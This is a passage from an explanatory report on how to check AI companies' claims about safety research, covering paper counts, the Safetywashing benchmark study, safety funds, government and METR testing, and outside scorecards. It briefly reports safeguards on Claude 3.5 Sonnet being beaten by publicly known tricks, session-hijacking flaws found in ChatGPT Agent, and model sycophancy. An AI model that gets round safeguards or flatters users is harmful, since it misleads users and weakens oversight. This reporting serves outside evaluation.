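Four of the 19 papers, or 21 per cent, have a fairly clear connection to severe risks. They are the three on supervising and understanding advanced models, and one on malicious use of AI by groups that include government-backed hackers. The same share of 300 papers would be 63, but even a random sample of 19 would be consistent with anything from about 6 to 46 per cent, or 18 to 137 papers. Google chose the 19 itself, so the estimate is even less reliable. The estimate may also be too low for recent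 work, because the report mentions research on biosecurity and on models that copy themselves, and no title in the selection refers to either.

A random sample of 100 papers from the full list would narrow the margin of error to about six percentage points either way. Two people could classify them in a few days. Google could make this possible by publishing a spreadsheet of titles and dates.

The number of papers would still be a poor measure of the amount of research, because one paper may take a large team a year and another may take an intern a summer. A team can also split one project into three papers. Google's count doesn't show how many of the papers its own staff led, or how the total compares with its other research.

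### Testing whether safety progress is only capability progress

Companies often support safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If every larger model scores better on a safety benchmark, a company can raise its score just by training a larger model. A paper about safety can therefore report an improvement that would have happened anyway. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, proposes a way to detect this.

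The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models, and they used it as each model's capability score.

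They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always meant safer. Spearman's correlation measures how closely two such rankings agree. Without ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five invented models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so *ρ* is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. If the safety ranks were 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3, the sum would be 26 and *ρ* would be −30 per cent.

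Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the average correlation between the general ability tests was 67.5 per cent. These are some of the paper's results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
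| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

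Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. A company that reports a better TruthfulQA score may have done nothing for safety beyond training a stronger model. A better sycophancy score is more impressive, because stronger models tended to do worse on that test. Ren and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had presented results on one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although that part had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability and the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

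A high correlation with capability suggests that the score might have risen without any safety research. It doesn't prove that capability caused the improvement, because the companies with the strongest models may also do the most safety training. The improvement is still useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the reason.

A low correlation doesn't guarantee quality either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that produced random numbers would have a correlation near zero. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 per cent would be consistent with a true one anywhere from about 0 to 70 per cent, so the dividing line is far less sharp than it looks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. Ren and colleagues recommend checking them again as training methods develop.

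Readers can check a single safety claim by comparing the company's model with others of similar capability. Suppose a company's new model scores 80 on a truthfulness test and its old one scored 70. If other models as capable as the new one typically score 78, and models as capable as the old one typically scored 70, then general progress could explain eight of the ten points. The company's safety research might explain the other two. To make the comparison, outsiders need the company's scores on ordinary capability tests, which most developers publish at launch.

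### Released tools and datasets

A tool is useful evidence because other people can try it. Google's filing mentions ShieldGemma, a set of models that detect harmful content, and SynthID-Text, which adds hidden watermarks to AI-written text. Anyone can confirm that both exist by downloading them, but the filing has no figures on how many developers use either one.

Google reports that 19,000 security professionals have taken its security questionnaire, which helps organisations find weaknesses in their AI systems. That shows interest, but it doesn't show that anyone fixed a weakness afterwards. Download counts have the same limitation, and automated systems can inflate them by fetching the same file repeatedly.

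Named users are better evidence because they can confirm or deny the claim. In its 2022 update, Google listed the New York Times, Wired, El País and Le Monde as users of Perspective API, its tool for spotting abusive comments. Outside research can provide similar evidence without the company's help. Ren and colleagues included Anthropic's Discrim-Eval among the benchmarks they tested. They evidently found it useful enough to run on models from many developers, and it turned out to measure something other than general capability.

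Some of the most widely used contributions are formats, such as the "model cards" that Google researchers proposed in 2019 as a standard way to describe what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. Google writes that many of the original headings still appear in model cards across the industry, and readers can check this by opening a few from other companies. A count of papers would give this proposal the same weight as the Imagen 3 paper.

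Strauss and colleagues found almost no published research on how widely developers who build on someone else's model use the recommended safeguards, or how well those safeguards work. Their database contained only four papers on moderation and filtering. A company that has released a filter could fill part of this gap by studying ten organisations that adopted it and publishing the results.

### Research that companies keep to themselves

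Companies publish only part of what they know, and they have some good reasons to hold research back. For example, details of a safeguard can help people defeat it. In a 2023 report, Google called the free exchange of ideas essential to its research philosophy, but also said it couldn't disclose some of its fairness testing methods "for security reasons". Both statements can be true, but outsiders can't tell how much the security exception covers.

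Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish. Delaney and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. Some findings go unpublished because nobody wants to spend weeks writing them up. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have the best data on how their products harm people but the least incentive to publish it, because the findings could hurt sales or be used against them in court.

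Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research declined generally between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting by the journalists Heikkilä and Morris that the company might be publishing less on purpose to protect its competitive position. They also suggest that the company's staff may have had less time to write papers after it went from being purely a research laboratory to running Gemini, Google's main AI product.

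*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* reports that the Google DeepMind safety researchers its writer knows seem to have more trouble than those elsewhere getting resources or permission to publish. This second-hand account is weak evidence because the researchers are anonymous and the post gives no details of any blocked paper. The post's figures also show a slight rise in the safety share of Google DeepMind's publications. If the company had been holding back safety papers more than other papers, that share should have fallen, unless its safety teams were growing quickly at the same time.

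A gap in a company's published record is more suspicious in some fields than in others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish, but think some research on attacks is safer kept private. If a company claims to have a large interpretability programme but has published nothing from it in two years, readers have good reason to doubt the claim. They would have much less reason to doubt a team studying biological weapons risks that had published nothing in the same period.

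Companies could reduce the uncertainty without revealing anything dangerous. Each year, they could publish how many safety studies they completed, how many they released, and how many they held back for security, for commercial reasons, or because nobody had written them up.

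## What partners and grant recipients can confirm

A company's report may omit its share of a fund or make a small gift sound large, but the university that received the gift knows the amount. Counterpart confirmation, meaning a statement or record from the other party to a collaboration, is one of the easiest ways to check a company's claims. Readers often don't need to ask for it, because universities, charities and government bodies tend to announce the money they give and receive.

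### What the other party has on file

How much a partner can confirm depends on the kind of collaboration. The table runs from the weakest kind to the strongest.

| Kind of collaboration | What the other party holds | What its records leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Invoices for dues, board seats, attendance lists | Whether the company did any research |
| Sponsorship | A contract for an event or prize, and the payment | Whether any research followed |
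| Credits | The award and a log of how much the researchers used | What the credits cost the company |
| Grants | An award letter, payments and progress reports | Whether the company would have given the money anyway |
| Joint research | A research agreement, shared data and drafts | Which results the company kept to itself |
| Outside testing with deep access | Dates, model versions and the findings sent to the company | Whether the company changed anything |

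The order is based on how much the company gives up, from a membership fee to staff time and secrecy. The size of a contribution can change its rank, since a $5 million grant is probably worth more than two days of shallow testing.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy the most advanced models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute.

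The Frontier Model Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024 is available on Siviq, a website that republishes American non-profits' returns. It shows $2 million in dues and just over $1 million in spending, including about $402,000 on pay, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. Each voting member appoints one director. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists $3 million in revenue for the following year and six company representatives on the board, with Amazon and Meta added to the four founders. The $2 million and $3 million totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company, but neither document states the fee.

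If that is right, membership is a substantial expense for a company, but the money goes more to coordination than to research. The Forum's own output is mostly guidance on testing and on safety frameworks. In March 2025 its members also signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, which is useful work that no company could do alone.

The research money is held separately in the AI Safety Fund, which Google mentioned in its Hiroshima filing. The four founders launched the fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic backers: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Schmidt Sciences replaced Eric Schmidt on later lists. The backers pledged more than $10 million, and the Forum now describes the fund as a $12 million initiative.

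The amount each of the four companies gave to the fund does not appear to be public, but the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) lists that charity's contribution as $1 million. The companies therefore gave at most $11 million in total, or $2.75 million each on average, and the true average must be lower because three other donors also contributed. If a company cites "a $10 million fund" as evidence of its own generosity, that figure is at least three and a half times the average contribution of the four companies.

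The money going out is better documented. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and just over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, a total of about $9.2 million. In the same annual report, the Forum's executive director says more than $10 million has been allocated. Administrative costs or grants not yet announced could explain the difference, but the Forum doesn't explain it.

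The rules for choosing projects changed over time. At first an independent non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund but planned to draw on the member companies' expertise, according to its *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). In April 2024 the institute invited the first grantees itself. Under the terms in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money could go only to research on models that companies had already deployed. This rule partly protects researchers, because they can study a public model without a company's favour. But the fund can't pay for research on a model before its release, when the findings could do most to change a company's plans.

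The second round was an open competition. Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024), issued in November, sought research on AI in cybersecurity, and other calls covered biosecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum made the awards that November and listed the winners in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, which reports more than 100 proposals and "a rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers. The Forum, whose directors come from the companies, now manages a fund for independent research on those companies' products. One of the winners, Apollo Research, also tests OpenAI's models before release.

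The fund has paid for work that people use. SecureBio, a non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus laboratories. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it to check whether a model gives the kind of help a bioweapons maker would need. Nemesys Insights built a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but in late 2025 the prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. Both organisations won funding again in the second round.

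The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has no third funding round open. The Forum says on its *AI Safety Fund* page that it is reserving the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems. By its own figures, less than $3 million remains before administration costs are deducted.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more than the Forum about how it chose the recipients of the Alignment Project, the £27 million fund to which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, then helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Outside experts and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60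 received funding.

OpenAI's grant probably let the fund support research that would otherwise have needed funding from elsewhere. The average award was about £450,000, so the grant would pay for roughly 12 projects, and AISI turned down 41 proposals that had been good enough for the shortlist.

Microsoft's contribution is much harder to determine. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the amount OpenAI contributed and then mentions "support from Microsoft and others". New backers contributed £12 million in total, of which £6.4 million came from Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several smaller funders combined. The public record confirms almost nothing beyond Microsoft's participation, so the company may have given most of that £6.4 million or very little of it.

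Amazon Web Services and Anthropic have backed the project since its launch in July 2025. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, they provided dedicated computing resources. AISI offers grantees cloud computing and model credits, and should know how much of each the grantees use. If AISI published those totals, readers could fairly compare Anthropic's in-kind contribution with OpenAI's cash.

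Companies seem to have limited influence over the choice of projects, but two members of the project's advisory board have relevant connections. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, won one of the 60 grants. Neither fact shows favouritism, since advisers may have had no vote on individual awards and LawZero is an obvious candidate for a grant. AISI could settle the matter by publishing its rules on conflicts of interest and saying who stepped aside from which decisions.

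It is too early to judge the research. The awards date from February 2026 and include long-term work, such as a Stanford project on making the results of AI training more predictable. In 2027 or 2028, readers will be able to check the list of grantees against published papers.

### Testing by government institutes

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced that its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. Such an agreement is a promise of access, so the tests the institute then ran are better evidence.

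CAISI's predecessor and AISI published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. They had tested the model before its release on biology, hacking, software development and the strength of its safeguards. They reported that publicly known tricks defeated the safeguards in most cases, which is good evidence that they could publish results unfavorable to the company. But they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

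Private testers have made similar complaints. METR, the non-profit that OpenAI named in its Hiroshima filing, tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, with access starting about three weeks before release. METR wrote that it had done the testing in a relatively short time, with only simple software around the model, and that it expected more effort to bring out better performance. A rushed test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one the model doesn't have. A company can truthfully report that outsiders tested its model even if they had too little time to find much.

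Testing can also lead a company to change its product. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It said an attacker could combine them with another weakness to take over a user's session about half the time, and that it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI could contradict this account if it were wrong.

Microsoft announced its own agreements with both institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The American agreement covers joint work on adversarial testing, including shared datasets and procedures, and Microsoft also mentions evaluations of models' capabilities for national security. When it presented its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft also listed the institutes in Australia and Singapore as partners. A company can do a great deal of joint research on tests without submitting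 its models to outside scrutiny, or the reverse. An institute could show which kind of work it did with Microsoft by listing which of the company's models it tested, on what dates, and whether it tested them before release.

### Microsoft's alliance of 18 universities

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a worldwide extension of its red team. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* reports "unrestricted gifts" to 18 university laboratories on six continents but does not state the amounts.

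Two recipients of Microsoft's gifts disclose the amount. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 gifts were that size, Microsoft spent $450,000 on them, slightly less than the average single grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round (about $473,000).

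A gift of $25,000 might pay for part of a doctoral student's year or the computing costs of one modest study. It can be very useful to a small laboratory, particularly in a country where research money is scarce. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, whom Microsoft quotes in its announcement, says such partnerships bring attention to local risks that researchers study in smaller academic settings. But a reader who knew only that Microsoft had formed a global alliance with 18 universities would probably imagine something much larger.

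The terms are good for independence. Microsoft sets no deliverables and says it doesn't want to steer the research towards its products. In another of its academic programmes, it tells applicants they can use a gift without restrictions, although it asks them for a budget. But the recipient of a gift without conditions owes no report, so neither side may ever be able to say what the money achieved.

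Microsoft chose the recipients. The Washington gift went to the laboratory of Emily Tseng, who had joined the university that spring from a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she worked on the company's AI safety efforts. She is a sensible choice because she is an expert in how people misuse technology against those close to them. But a company that picks researchers it already knows is less likely to hear from unfamiliar critics.

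In the second part of EXTRA, specialists in particular languages, regions or types of attack will join Microsoft's red team in testing. This could be more substantive than the gifts, because the specialists would work directly on Microsoft's systems. Microsoft doesn't report how many it has recruited, what it pays them or whether they may publish.

A university's announcement is strong evidence of how much money it received, because its press office knows the figure. But its description of the programme often comes from the company. Pistorius, for example, attributes several statements about EXTRA's purpose to Microsoft. If eighteen universities repeated one company's description, they would still count as only one source.

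### What to ask a partner

The most revealing question is whether the partner may publish without the company's approval. To its credit, METR disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. A company can easily defend a right to check a draft for trade secrets within, say, 30 days. But if it can block publication altogether, the public may see only the results the company likes, even if the company never uses that power.

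Control over access can have the same effect as an explicit veto. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued that companies' ordinary terms of use discourage independent testing, because researchers who try to make a model misbehave risk losing their accounts. They proposed that companies promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith. A partner with a written guarantee of access until the end of the project is much better protected than one who depends on a friendly contact at the company.

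Researchers who are free to publish can still lose access to the data they studied. Suppose a university studies a million conversations on a company's servers and finds that a chatbot often gives dangerous medical advice. If the company owns the data and deletes it when the contract ends, nobody can check the finding or revisit it when a new model comes out. The agreement should let the researchers keep a copy or, if privacy concerns prevent that, let another team repeat the analysis on the company's systems.

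Finally, someone at the company should be responsible for acting on the results. A partner can usually say who received its findings, how long the company took to reply and what it did in response. If a partner sent a report to a general email address and heard nothing, that is strong evidence that the company's participation was nominal, however large the grant.

These terms are separate from the money. In an invented example, University A gets $2 million, but the company approves every paper and can cancel with a week's notice. University B gets no cash, but it has guaranteed access to a model for a year, may publish after a 30-day security check, and has a named engineer who must answer each finding in writing. A report that listed only sums would make the partnership with A look more serious, although the one with B is more likely to produce research that the public can trust and the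 company will use.

### Whether company money shapes findings

Even a researcher with excellent funding terms may be reluctant to criticize a funder. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined tenure-track computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that just over half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from a large technology company. The share rose to more than four in five when they also counted funding or employment from earlier in the scientists' careers.

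These figures show that the ties are common, so it's hard to find a well-qualified reviewer without any. They don't show whether the ties changed anyone's conclusions, because Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare the findings of funded and unfunded researchers.

In the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) pooled earlier papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with independent ones. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion in its favour. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.34 would mean 67 out of 100 sponsored ones did. Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. The bias may come from choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a low dose of a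 competing drug.

Tobacco is the extreme case. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 per cent). The industry may have sought out people who already agreed with it as well as influencing those it paid, but the published literature was equally distorted either way.

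How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. A drug trial often decides whether a product reaches the market, so the sponsor has a strong interest in one result. A company that funds research on the mathematics of training has no such interest. Tests of a company's own model and studies of whether its chatbot harms users are much closer to the medical case. They warrant the most suspicion, while most of the theoretical work in the Alignment Project, for example, warrants fairly little.

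The choice of topic is probably a bigger problem than false results. A company doesn't have to pressure researchers if it funds research on the misuse of AI by criminals and never funds research on addiction to its chatbot. Each paper could be honest and careful, and the research as a whole would still suit the company.

### Why researchers work with companies anyway

Researchers who accept company support can reasonably reply that they often can't do the work without it. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or the raw reasoning a model produces before answering. Nicolas Papernot, a University of Toronto professor quoted in Microsoft's announcement of EXTRA, says that partnerships give researchers access to frontier technology so that they can understand how models work. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI let it see the model's reasoning, which made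 the test considerably better, and in return OpenAI got control over the text of METR's report. A tester who refused those terms would have stayed fully independent but learned less about the model.

A firewall can protect researchers who need a company's money. The company pays into a fund, and people it doesn't appoint choose the projects and publish the results. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980, with half its funding from the US government and half from vehicle makers. Industry groups had challenged two major studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that confirmed the link, even though this went against the vehicle makers' interests.

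The Alignment Project has a fairly strong firewall because a government institute runs the selection. The AI Safety Fund had a fairly strong one while Meridian was in charge, but it is now weaker. EXTRA has no firewall for selection, since Microsoft picked the laboratories, but the laboratories have considerable freedom afterwards because EXTRA sets no conditions.

Putting a company's money in an independent fund does little to protect testers' access to its models, however. The fund can hold five years of the company's money and spend it on the company's harshest critics, but the company still has to grant access to each new model, so testers have an incentive to be polite. Laws or contracts that guarantee approved testers access would weaken that incentive more than any grant could.

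## Outside scorecards, past promises and staff accounts

A university can confirm its own grant but usually can't judge a company's safety research as a whole. Outside graders try to do this by collecting the same kinds of evidence on several companies. Other researchers check whether companies kept their past promises. Employees who resign sometimes describe things that no outsider could have seen.

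### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reached its fourth edition in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

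Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the domains closest to their own field. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Under the stated boundaries, the score is a C, 0.02 short of a C+, so a one-step difference on this scale means little.

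Research counts for little in these totals. Only two of the 37 indicators directly cover it, one on a company's own technical safety research and one on its support for outside researchers. Both are in the Existential Safety domain, which also has indicators for the company's strategy for extreme risks and its monitoring of models used in-house. If a reviewer weighted those four indicators equally, the two on research would make up a twelfth of the overall grade. Going from an F to an A on both would raise a company's overall grade by a third of a point, about enough to move it from a C to a C+.

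Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ for Existential Safety, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed. The institute says the top three scored above the rest only because of their research records and their support for outsiders. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three. The D+ therefore mostly reflects companies' plans for controlling very advanced AI, and quoting it as a grade for research would be a mistake.

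### What the grading sheets contain

The evidence the reviewers saw is more useful than the grades for testing a claim about research. The institute publishes this evidence in "grading sheets", along with the survey answers. The publication counts cover 2023 to May 2026.

| Company | Safety publications | Support for outside researchers | Survey answer on safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Funded four-month fellowships; mentoring; credits, usually $1,000 | Four teams named, no headcount |
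| Google DeepMind | 40 | Mentoring; a fund said to pay out $5–15 million a year | None printed |
| OpenAI | 28 | $7.5 million for the Alignment Project; mentoring; credits up to $1,000 | Two leaders and eight teams or projects named, no headcount |
| Meta | 9 | Early model access for outside testers; no grants or mentoring found | Teams named, no headcount |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | Downloadable models | No survey response |
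| Z.ai | 0 | Downloadable models | One team with "10+" technical staff |
| DeepSeek | 0 | Downloadable models, including versions from partway through training | No survey response |
| Mistral | 0 | Downloadable models | No survey response |
| xAI | 0 | None found | No survey response |

The institute counted only work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm, which is why it credits Google DeepMind with 40 publications while Google mentions more than 300 in its Hiroshima filing. A company with a count of zero may still have people working on safety. Z.ai's team, for example, blocks jailbreaks and builds filters, but the institute treats that as product safety.

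The most surprising entry is Google DeepMind's fund, which at $5–15 million a year could easily exceed OpenAI's single grant to the Alignment Project. But the institute's source is a third-party website that lists grants, and the institute cites no Google page. Until Google or a recipient confirms the fund, the figure is a lead to check.

The sheets also leave things out. They credit OpenAI for the Alignment Project, but Anthropic's entry omits its backing of the same project since the 2025 launch. The AI Safety Fund is missing too, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped to found it. Anyone relying on the sheets alone would underrate Anthropic's support for outside research, but could correct that by checking the recipients' websites.

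Researchers can examine the inner workings of a downloadable model, which they can't do with $1,000 in credits for a closed one, so the institute describes downloadable models as "de facto deep access". But the four companies would presumably have released these models even if no safety researcher had wanted them, so the releases show little additionality.

The institute's survey usefully asked companies how many full-time technical staff were on each safety team, and asked them to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Only Z.ai gave a number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no staff numbers. Olson's estimate of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI is rough, and OpenAI could have given the actual figure in its survey response.

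Other answers were more revealing. OpenAI disclosed that outside safety tests of its model finished only after many of its staff were already using it, which a company would not volunteer in a press release. It also said that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it, has committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. Foundational safety research is one of the stated purposes, but OpenAI doesn't say what share of the money it will get. In spring 2027 readers can check how much the foundation has paid out and how much of that was for safety research.

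### Self-reports inside the score

Filing a Hiroshima report is one of the 37 indicators. The institute lists a "substantive submission" for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This is generous, because most of Anthropic's 2025 answers only referred readers to its website, and OpenAI answered the question about research collaborations by pointing to its answer about watermarks.

A company can raise its grade by filing a self-report, and a reader may then use the grade to decide whether to believe the self-report. The direct effect is small, because filing is one of ten indicators in its domain and, with equal weights, makes up a sixtieth of the total. The larger problem is that much of the other evidence also comes from the companies. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its grades are much better evidence that a company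 has published little than that what it published is true.

### Objections to the index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and this affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company could do excellent safety research and still disagree with that policy. Some reviewers are campaigners too, such as Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation.

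In the institute's defence, outside reviewers award the grades, not its own staff. It chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and most are academics. It also publishes the evidence, so a sceptic can regrade the companies or ignore the indicator on superintelligence. But it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel broadly agreed or one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade.

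Reviewers also choose their own weights within a domain. One might grade Existential Safety almost entirely on strategy, and another mainly on published research. The institute wants experts to use their judgment but concedes that this can make grading less consistent. Publishing the average weight reviewers gave each indicator would help readers interpret the grades.

Another objection is that companies lose marks for not disclosing information. When the institute rated whistleblowing policies, it gave zero points wherever it found no information, and it acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. If Mistral or xAI raised this objection, it would be fair to reply that companies can fix the problem by answering the survey. Sometimes a company discloses little because it does little. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI,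 and Olson independently estimated that only two or three people there worked on safety full-time.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A second scorecard, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), measures disclosure. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton score developers on 100 indicators of how openly they describe a model, the data and computing power behind it, and how people use it. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

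The average score fell from 58 to 41 in a year, partly because the researchers had replaced some indicators and made others stricter. A change in participation is easier to interpret. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral had both prepared reports in 2024, but the researchers had to compile those two companies' reports for 2025.

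The index is more useful as a guide to how far outsiders can check a company's claims in general than as a measure of how much safety research the company does. Google and OpenAI, for instance, scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and design. A reader who can't learn how large a model is is unlikely to learn how much computing power the company's safety team received.

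### Promises to the White House

Past promises make good tests because the company can no longer choose what it is judged on. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the eight commitments that the White House first obtained in July 2023 and that sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. The researchers split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using a phrase from the original. A company earned a point if its own public documents, rather than leaks or press reports, showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what the phrase described.

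The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. Membership may have helped, since companies earned points for sharing information through the Forum, but its members were also among the largest developers and had the most staff to document their work.

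Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 decisions. That is only about midway between perfect agreement and the 50 per cent expected if each had awarded points at random about half the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements by discussion. They blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

The commitment to research on societal risks is one example of the vague wording. In it, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. The average score across these four points was 55 per cent, and Google earned all four. Twelve of the 16 companies earned the point for safety research. The exceptions were Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI.

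That point is a poor measure of how much research a company does. Anthropic earned it for work on interpretability and on supervising advanced models, and Amazon earned it for developing and sharing safety tools. Apple also earned it. Apple tied with Anthropic at 50 per cent on the commitment as a whole because the researchers found evidence of Apple's work on privacy but not of Anthropic's. The tie doesn't mean that the two companies had done equal amounts of research on the risks of AI.

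Adobe had published research on fairness, but the researchers decided that this wasn't safety research and gave Adobe no point. Adobe could reasonably feel that it had kept its promise, because the title of the commitment mentions "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". The White House had never defined safety research, so the researchers had to supply their own definition afterwards.

Companies with no audio or image generator automatically got full marks for watermarking, which accounts for four of Anthropic's 24 points. The paper also gives the average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. One table includes three points for Palantir that the abstract leaves out, which accounts for the difference. The researchers published every score, so readers can trace such errors.

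The study is perhaps most useful where it compares companies' own accounts with the text of the promise. Two companies described something real and presented it as what they had promised. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for that, because the commitment was to share more than the public already gets. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws, but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

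Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a company did more than it would have done without the promise. OpenAI and Anthropic did safety research before July 2023 and would surely have continued without the White House commitments. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business. They recommend that, within six months of making a promise, companies report what they have done about it, partly to show whether they changed anything.

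### Promises at the AI summits

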